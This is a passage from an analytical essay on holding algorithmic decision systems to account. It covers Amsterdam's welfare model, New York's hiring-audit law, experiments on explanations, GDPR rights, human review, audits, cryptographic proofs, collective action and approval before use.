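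Early tests found bias, so the city revised the model. In a pilot on real applications, some bias remained, including against women, and the city abandoned the project. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* later used a public records request to obtain several versions of the model and data on how it had rated applicants. They reported on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website that officials had followed the recommended practices for fair AI and still found the system neither fair nor effective.

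This is the best outcome of the five cases. A faulty system affected only a few months of applications, and outsiders could check the official version of events afterwards. But it is hard to tell how much publication contributed, because the evidence against the model came from the city's own pilot and the reporters got their files after the decision. The most important factors seem to have been that the city measured bias on real cases, had said beforehand that it might stop, and had officials with the authority to do so. Michigan could have obtained similar information all along but did not look for it until people sued. The city's register may also have made it more embarrassing to ignore a bad result.

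The case could also discourage openness. Because Amsterdam was open about its algorithm, it faced an international investigation into why a system meant to be fair was not. Cities that disclose nothing about their algorithms give reporters little to investigate.

### New York asked employers to publish their bias

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test of compulsory disclosure by private companies. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

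The audit's central figure is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so under this law an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

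Five months after the law took effect, few employers seemed to be publishing audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers, including 14 reports and 12 notices among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York. The employers came from a list of companies that recruit graduates of one university, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of work, such as warehouse jobs.

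These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can use the same software, and one can escape the law by saying that its recruiters' impressions count for more. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing report might mean either that the employer has broken the law or that it has no tool to report.

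Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few given that auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fell below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, probably because a bad ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. Not publishing risked a fine of at most $1,500 a day, and the regulator might never ask for the results. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down.

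By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all of that software falls under the law.

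Missing data could change many of the results. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 applicants did not state their sex and five of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 0.3, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect.

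A forum with real powers could have compensated for some of this, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law mainly by waiting for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work up to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It also reports that the department found one problem among the 32 companies it examined, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

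In response to that audit, the department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that under a new commissioner the department has more staff and money and treats algorithmic decision-making as a priority. So far, the comptroller's scrutiny of the regulator seems to have achieved more than the employers' disclosures to job seekers.

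The law has changed at least one employer's behaviour. The employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had dropped them for jobs in New York to comply. Whether this helped candidates depends on the fairness of the recruiters who took over, and nobody has to audit them.

### What explanations do to the people who get them

Most people in these cases never got a usable explanation, so we can't tell from the cases how one would have affected them. Researchers can test the effects of explanations in experiments, but usually with invented decisions.

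Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, described refused loans, insurance prices and other decisions to participants and varied the style of explanation. After interviewing 19 people, they ran two online experiments. In one, 325 participants each saw a single style, and the style had no clear effect on how just they thought the decision was. In the other, 65 participants saw several styles and distinguished between them. They tended to dislike explanations that compared the applicant with one similar past customer. A real applicant normally gets only one explanation and has nothing to compare it with, so the style may affect perceived fairness less than designers hope.

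Giving people reasons for a decision seems to increase trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found this when it tested two government decisions, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Some of the added trust extended to the official involved, which benefits the agency even if the official hasn't earned it. The effects differed between the two scenarios.

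People who understand an algorithm better don't necessarily trust it more. In an experiment on university admissions by Cheng and colleagues (2019), 199 participants used different interfaces to learn how an algorithm worked. Those who could change an applicant's details and see the result understood the algorithm better, but took longer. They trusted it about as much as the other participants did.

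Disclosure may affect trust most among people who have reason to complain. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students on an online course whose classmates had graded their work. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading less, unless they received a short explanation of how the grade was calculated. When a longer explanation included more of the raw figures, their trust fell again. The explanations did not affect trust among students who got the grade they expected.

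People may accept a bad decision because it comes with an explanation, even an empty one. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people queuing at a photocopier to let someone go first with five pages. Sixty per cent agreed when given no reason, 94 per cent when told the person was in a hurry, and 93 per cent when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". For 20 pages the figures were 24, 42 and 24 per cent, so the empty reason stopped working when the favour was larger. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found signs of a similar effect with software. In their laboratory study of 30 people, empty explanations of nutritional advice produced about as much trust as real ones. People who have lost a benefit have far more at stake than someone waiting for a photocopier, and they may read explanations more carefully.

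A misleading explanation is more dangerous than an empty one. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a bail-decision model that relied on race and gender, and showed different explanations of it to people with a background in law or criminal justice. Few trusted the model when the explanation mentioned race and gender. Participants were almost ten times as likely to trust the same model when the explanation instead used details correlated with race and gender. They could see only the explanation, so their training did not help them detect the problem.

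There is much less evidence on whether explanations make people more willing to appeal. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) used a fictional loan decision to test explanations and the chance to contest the decision separately, with 267 participants. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. This suggests that people value the two for different reasons and that an explanation can't replace an appeal. But perceived fairness is a poor measure of whether people can correct a process's mistakes.

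If an agency starts sending explanations and then gets fewer appeals, it can't tell from the drop alone whether it has done well. Some people will have learned from the explanation that the decision was right, but others may have accepted a wrong decision because the explanation was polite. To distinguish these cases, the agency would have to recheck a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

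### The limits of seeing inside

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people expect too much from looking inside algorithms, and they list ten limits of transparency. Their paper is conceptual, and the cases test some of its claims better than others.

One limit of transparency is that it can have no connection to power. If disclosure has no consequences for those it exposes, they may carry on, and the public may become cynical. Robodebt is a strong example, since the government continued the scheme after the public knew the method and the tribunal had rejected it. The Dutch election is harder to interpret because voters knew about the affair but were also choosing a government in a pandemic and weighing many other issues.

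Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency makes individuals responsible for finding information, interpreting it and acting on it. Local Law 144 does almost exactly this to candidates, who are expected to find the audit, understand the impact ratios and perhaps apply elsewhere, without knowing whether the other employer is any fairer. Employers don't have to assess people another way unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it, and candidates can't sue under Local Law 144.

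Automated systems change over time, so a disclosure about one can become outdated. When audits are overwritten, as in New York, the public may lose even the outdated version. Reporters could compare several versions of Amsterdam's model only because the city had kept them all.

In the experiments, transparency often created trust, which complicates another of the ten limits, that it doesn't necessarily do so. The greater worry is that people's trust may depend on how an explanation sounds, which an organisation can improve without improving its decisions. Ananny and Crawford also warn against valuing seeing over understanding, but that warning applies better to a neural network than to Robodebt, where people understood the calculation and still got debt notices.

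Their alternative is to hold the whole system of people and machines to account instead of looking inside one component. For Robodebt, this would have meant examining the legal advice, the ministers' instructions and the unpublished tribunal decisions along with the formula, which is roughly what the Royal Commission did. The Commission still relied on disclosure, but it chose what to ask for, and witnesses had to answer. However, an inquiry that spreads responsibility over a whole system can end up blaming nobody in particular, which is Bovens's problem of many hands again.

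## What must be added to an explanation before anyone can be held to account?

Robodebt recipients who understood the government's formula still had to find old payslips and dispute the debt on their own. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale object to explanation rights largely because they leave this work to individuals. They compare explanations with online consent, where privacy law relies on people to read and agree to a company's privacy policy. Few people read these policies and nobody can negotiate them, so ticking a box mainly legitimises whatever the company does. Edwards and Veale fear a similar "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation.

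They also point out that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while the harm often comes from how a system classifies groups. The right to have one's data erased has the same weakness. Suppose a model has learned from fitness-tracker data that a certain pattern of movement is associated with a rare disease. One woman who withdraws her data will hardly change the model, because it learned the pattern from many people. To change it, she would have to persuade the others to withdraw their data too, and they would probably have to reveal health information to one another.

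Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, favour building better systems from the start and giving regulators and campaign groups the power to review whole systems. They still keep a place for individual rights, but give more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act for users.

Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, defends individual rights as one half of a larger scheme. She separates three reasons for regulating automated decisions. The first is to prevent errors and bias, which audits and technical standards can do well. She thinks individual rights are indispensable for the other two, which are to respect people's dignity and to make sure that decisions rest on legitimate reasons. Her example is a driver caught speeding on the way to hospital. A human official can take the emergency into account even if nobody programmed the software to do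 so, but a regulator who improves the software's average accuracy does not help this driver.

Individual rights may also help regulators. The GDPR leaves much of the supervision of algorithms to companies and authorities and gives outsiders little part in it. Kaminski therefore expects campaign groups and the press to combine what individuals learn into an account of the whole system, although she warns that this will be slow and expensive.

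The Dutch fine against Uber partly supports both sides. The drivers' complaints started the case, as we would expect from Kaminski's argument, but they led to a fine only because a human rights organisation and a regulator took them up.

The main proposals for adding to explanations contribute to different stages of accountability, as Bovens defines them:

| Addition | Giving an account | Questioning | Judgment and consequences |
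|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to justify | Reasons for the decision as well as its causes | Gives people something to dispute | None without a forum |
| Human review | A reviewer's reasons, if the law requires them | A second look at one case | The reviewer can reverse the decision |
| Independent audit | Evidence about the whole system | Tests the organisation's claims | Only if somebody acts on the findings |
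| Cryptographic proof | Proof that the organisation applied the rule it had fixed | Covers only the properties somebody thought to ask about | None without a forum |
| Representative action, union or ombudsman | Documents that individuals could not get | Questions on behalf of many people | A court order, a bargain or a recommendation |
| Approval before use | A public case for the system | Hearings and consultation | Refusal of permission |

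### Reasons that a person can dispute

Łukasz Górski, who develops explanation software as well as writing about the law, argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that technical explanations amount to a "regulatory fiction". A bank can comply with the law on paper while its customer learns nothing she can use. The argument goes like this:

1. Explanation techniques come from the needs of developers, who want to find faults in their models.
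2. Consumers need knowledge that lets them act to protect their interests.
3. The raw results of these techniques don't provide such knowledge, and neither does a notice that AI was involved.
4. The right to explanation must therefore include a legal justification.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between reaching a conclusion and defending it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but not a record of what happened in their brain during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score shouldn't be able to defer to the score in the same way.

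A credit refusal shows what the extra duty would add. Suppose a woman applies for a loan in a country where she has lived for fourteen months. All the figures are invented:

| What the bank tells her | What she can dispute |
|---|---|
| An AI system assessed your application | Nothing in particular |
| The length of your credit history lowered your score by 22 points | Whether the bank has the right length |
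| You would have got the loan with 24 months of credit history | The same, though she also knows when to reapply |
| We must check that you can repay. Of our borrowers with less than two years of credit history, 9 per cent defaulted, compared with 3 per cent of the others. Nothing else in your file offset this risk | Whether the bank should have considered other evidence that she repays, and whether its policy treats immigrants lawfully |

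If she paid off a mortgage in her previous country, she has a good answer to the last statement. The bank counts credit history because it wants to know whether she repays her debts, and her foreign records show that she does. The other statements would not have prompted this reply, because they don't give the bank's reason for counting credit history.

But the bank writes the justification, and she cannot check the 9 and 3 per cent. A convincing reason may also differ from the one that led to the refusal. Lawyers have long suspected that judges' published reasons are not always their real ones, so the comparison with judges adds to this worry. A justification is therefore safe only alongside an accurate explanation of what the bank did. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules. In Veldanda's experiment, language models justified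 opposite decisions about the same applicant, so the justification would have to come mostly from the rules.

Górski thinks the law already supports a duty to justify. Under European regulators' guidelines, companies should say why they consider each category of data relevant, and Berlin's data protection authority has required a justification for an automated decision. The CJEU has not recognised a duty to justify.

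Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that the justification should go mainly to regulators. They imagine a driver who is paralysed in a crash after a wheel comes off and receives a report on the forces and molecules involved. The report is correct, but the driver wants to know why the wheel came off a car that the manufacturer had serviced a month earlier. Similarly, they argue, an institution should have to defend the choices it made in designing a system, including its commercial aims, to a body with the information and power to reject the defence. A regulator could demand the bank's default figures and test them. It probably would not look at one woman's foreign mortgage, so she still needs to be given reasons for the decision in her case.

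### A reviewer who can overturn the decision

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people ask for human intervention, and many governments promise that a person will check their software's recommendations. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. Reviewers often defer to incorrect recommendations, and they also overrule correct ones.

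Overriding a recommendation based on a risk score can introduce bias. Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override it. Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges overrode the default more often for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect saw some incorrect risk scores because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. The staff could compare the scores with the caller's account and other records, which a reviewer who sees only the software's output cannot do.

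In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in the Netherlands and found that participants had no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily if it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits affair did not show this pattern, perhaps because the affair had made them more alert to discrimination. The cases were invented, and participants had no backlog to clear. Real reviewers often do, as Green observed in comments about Google's account bans, reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

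An agency can't show that its reviewers are any good just by publishing how often they overrule the software. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a caseworker checks every refusal:

| | Careful caseworker | Hurried caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals reversed | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct refusals reversed by mistake | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Share of refusals reversed | 10.5% | 6.5% |
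| Wrong decisions after the review | 85 | 125 |

After the hurried caseworker's review, more decisions are wrong than when the software decided alone. Outsiders couldn't tell this from the reversal rate, because reversing 6.5 per cent of decisions looks like independent judgment. The agency could find out by occasionally giving reviewers a case for which it already knows the right answer.

Green also objects that human oversight can shift blame away from the people responsible. If an agency buys faulty software and assigns a caseworker to check it, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker for whatever goes wrong. A law can reduce this risk by requiring the agency to give reviewers enough time and authority, and by keeping the agency liable for the reviewers' mistakes.

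Review is still the only addition here that can quickly restore one person's benefit. It works best when the reviewer considers evidence the software never had, such as the woman's foreign mortgage. But a successful review leaves the rule in place for everyone else, as happened with Robodebt.

### What an auditor can establish

An auditor can look for faults that affect many people, but how much they find depends heavily on their access to the system. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) explains why computer scientists consider testing from the outside the weakest method. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs may discover that a system treats two similar people differently, but not why. The programmer may have written a special rule for one of them, or the system may be very sensitive to small changes in its inputs.

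Tests also reveal little about files that nobody has tried. Suppose a model uses 60 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. At a million files a second, testing every combination would take more than 36,000 years. Estimating an average error rate is much easier. A random sample of 1,000 decisions is usually enough to get within about three percentage points, provided the auditor can find out which decisions were wrong. Tests from the outside can therefore measure common problems well but will often miss rare ones.

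| Access | What the auditor can establish | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Approval rates for different groups, and the effect of changing one detail in the tested files | The cause of a difference, and rare faults |
| Code and model | Which data the system uses, which cases it must treat alike, many special rules | Whether the organisation really used this version |
| Logs, contracts and internal papers | Which version ran, who approved it, how often staff overruled it, which warnings managers received | Anything nobody recorded, or that somebody altered |

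Access to the code makes testing far more efficient. If the auditor can see that a program treats everyone under a certain income the same way, one test covers all of them. Even so, experts can miss a deliberately hidden rule, and programmers hold contests to write harmful code that passes inspection. Rice's theorem also rules out any general method that could determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property. An auditor may still be able to check a particular program, especially if its developers designed it for testing.

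Records are often the most useful evidence about responsibility. An auditor who had only the Robodebt formula could not have learned that lawyers had warned against it in 2014. But somebody who wants to hide a mistake can rewrite logs unless the organisation sends copies to a system its own staff can't change.

Few outsiders have a right to this access. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making*, the regulation gives neither the people affected nor independent third parties a right to scrutinise a whole decision system. Unless a regulator audits the system, campaign groups therefore depend on leaks, freedom of information requests or data from volunteers.

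Someone also has to pay for audits. Under New York's hiring law, employers choose and pay their own auditors, and some employers have kept bad results to themselves. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for leniency.

There is good evidence from another field that this can change. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally picked and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their results rechecked. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Fairness is harder to measure than pollution, so the result may not fully apply to hiring software. But a regulator could assign auditors itself and pay them from a fee charged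 to every company that uses the software.

### Proof without disclosure

A lender may refuse an audit to keep its model secret. Kroll and colleagues describe how it could prove some facts about its decisions without revealing the model.

The scheme relies on a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. One common way to make one is:

> c = H(r, x)

Here x is the file containing the lender's rule, and r is a long random number that serves as the key to the envelope. H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The lender publishes the string c and keeps x and r. Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from c, and the lender can't later produce a different rule and key that give the same c.

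It also relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind man that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. She says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. When she is right every time, he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

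For credit decisions, the scheme could work like this:

1. Before it knows who will apply, the lender publishes a commitment A to its rule, somewhere that reliably establishes the date.
2. For each application, it makes a commitment B to the applicant's data and a commitment C to the decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C.
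4. Anyone can check the proof. The lender can also give the applicant the keys to B and C, so that she can see whether they contain her data and her result.
5. If she challenges the decision, a court can order the lender to open A and can verify that nobody has changed the rule since.

If the lender uses the same A for everyone, the public knows it applied the same rule to everyone and didn't invent one to exclude a particular person. Without step 3, a dishonest lender could put nonsense in the envelope and nobody would notice until a court opened it. A lender could still destroy the key to A, but the court could then presume the worst about the missing rule.

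The scheme can also let people check random selections. If an agency picks some benefit claims at random for investigation, its staff could rerun the program until it selects the people they want. Kroll and colleagues propose that the program calculate all its random choices from one starting number, taken from something like a public dice roll. Anyone with the rule and the number can then reproduce the selection.

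But the proof doesn't show whether the rule is any good. Australia could have proved that it divided every Robodebt recipient's annual income by 26, exactly as its program specified. The lender in Finland could have proved that it gave every man fewer points than a comparable woman. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a verified program may still follow an unlawful or socially unacceptable specification. The proof also can't show that the data in B are true.

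A lender can prove more specific properties of its scoring system, for example that changing an applicant's gender would leave the score the same. But somebody has to choose the right property to prove. A system could pass the gender test and still penalise part-time work, which more women than men do.

Researchers have begun to try such proofs on realistic data. *ZK-SR117* (2026) uses 32,768 records of American mortgage applications from 2022 to prove a bank's demographic-parity gap, the difference between groups' approval rates. It divides the records into 32 batches, and each proof takes less than four seconds. The combined result came within 0.0029 of the true figure. The paper also proposes a protocol against banks that select flattering cases, and proofs about a model's robustness and its changes over time, but it reports no test results for these designs. *Show Me You Comply... Without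 Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies a similar framework to a financial risk audit and leaves industry trials to future work.

An auditor could therefore soon receive a proven gap of, say, eight percentage points without seeing the model or any customer's file. A regulator or court would still have to decide whether eight points is acceptable. A lender that can publish a readable model, as Rudin recommends, has less need for this scheme. The scheme is more valuable for fraud detection, where some secrecy is reasonable.

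### Acting for many people

In 2017 the American academic David Carroll tried to find out what data the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held on him. When the company went into liquidation, Carroll challenged this in court because he thought the answer would show how such firms affect democracy, but he lost. Luminate's *The Data Delusion* uses the case to show how hard it is for individuals to seek a remedy for harm to a whole society.

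A representative action, such as the class action over Robodebt, lets an organisation or a few claimants sue for everyone in the same position. In the EU, people can ask a non-profit body to exercise their data protection rights for them, and since June 2023 approved consumer organisations have been able to seek court orders and compensation under common rules. The claimants share one expert and one set of documents, and the defendant finds it harder to pay the person with the best case to drop it.

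These actions take years and somebody has to finance them, so lawyers and funders tend to prefer cases with large, easily proven losses. If a thousand people each missed one job interview, their losses are small and hard to prove. A settlement can also end a case before a court rules on the system.

Trade unions can act without a lawsuit, because an employer needs its workers' cooperation. Since 2021, Spanish law has required companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions. A representative who hears the same complaint from 50 delivery riders can recognise a fault that each rider took for bad luck, and can bargain over it. Unions have also gone to court: one took part in the SyRI case, and another brought the Houston teachers' case. Job applicants rejected by software usually have no union to represent them at that company.

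Complaining to an ombudsman is free, and the ombudsman can often demand documents. The results depend on what the ombudsman can do next. Finland's ombudsman could take the refused loan applicant's case to a tribunal, but the Dutch ombudsman could only make recommendations about the childcare benefits.

### Permission before use

All the routes so far start after the system is built, and most start after it has harmed people. An impact assessment makes an organisation examine the risks first, and the GDPR requires one before high-risk uses of personal data. Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, see these assessments as a link between individual rights and supervision of the whole system, because a company that has documented its choices can use those records to explain a decision.

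The link is weak in practice. The GDPR doesn't generally require companies to publish their assessments, and Kaminski observes that most of these stay inside the company or go to a regulator. An organisation that assesses itself in private can call a serious risk acceptable without anyone contradicting it.

Green proposes a stricter procedure for government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it promises will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. This would shift the burden of proof from citizens, who now usually have to show that a system is harmful, to the agency, which would have to show that it is suitable.

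The procedure might well have stopped Robodebt, because the department would have had to state its legal basis in public when its own lawyers doubted it had one. It would have been less useful against SyRI, because the Dutch parliament had passed the legislation that the court later rejected. A majority can approve a system that mainly burdens a minority, so approval can't replace judicial review.

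Legislators also have to decide before the best evidence exists. Amsterdam found the remaining bias in its welfare model only by trying it on real applications. Legislators could therefore approve a limited pilot at first, and let that approval expire unless the agency reported error rates and results for different groups. An expiry date would also force someone to review a system that no longer got any attention.

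An agency might get approval for one model and later run another. A commitment to the approved version would help, because the agency could prove that each decision came from that version and would need fresh approval for any important change. The proof wouldn't show whether the rule is a good one, but in this procedure the legislature has already judged that.

Parliament can hardly vote on every bank's scoring model. A financial regulator could approve the riskier ones, as regulators already do with some other products. But Gillis and Simons note that regulators can hold companies to account without being democratic themselves. So citizens would need to know which models the regulator had approved and why, and parliament would need to question the regulator about those decisions.
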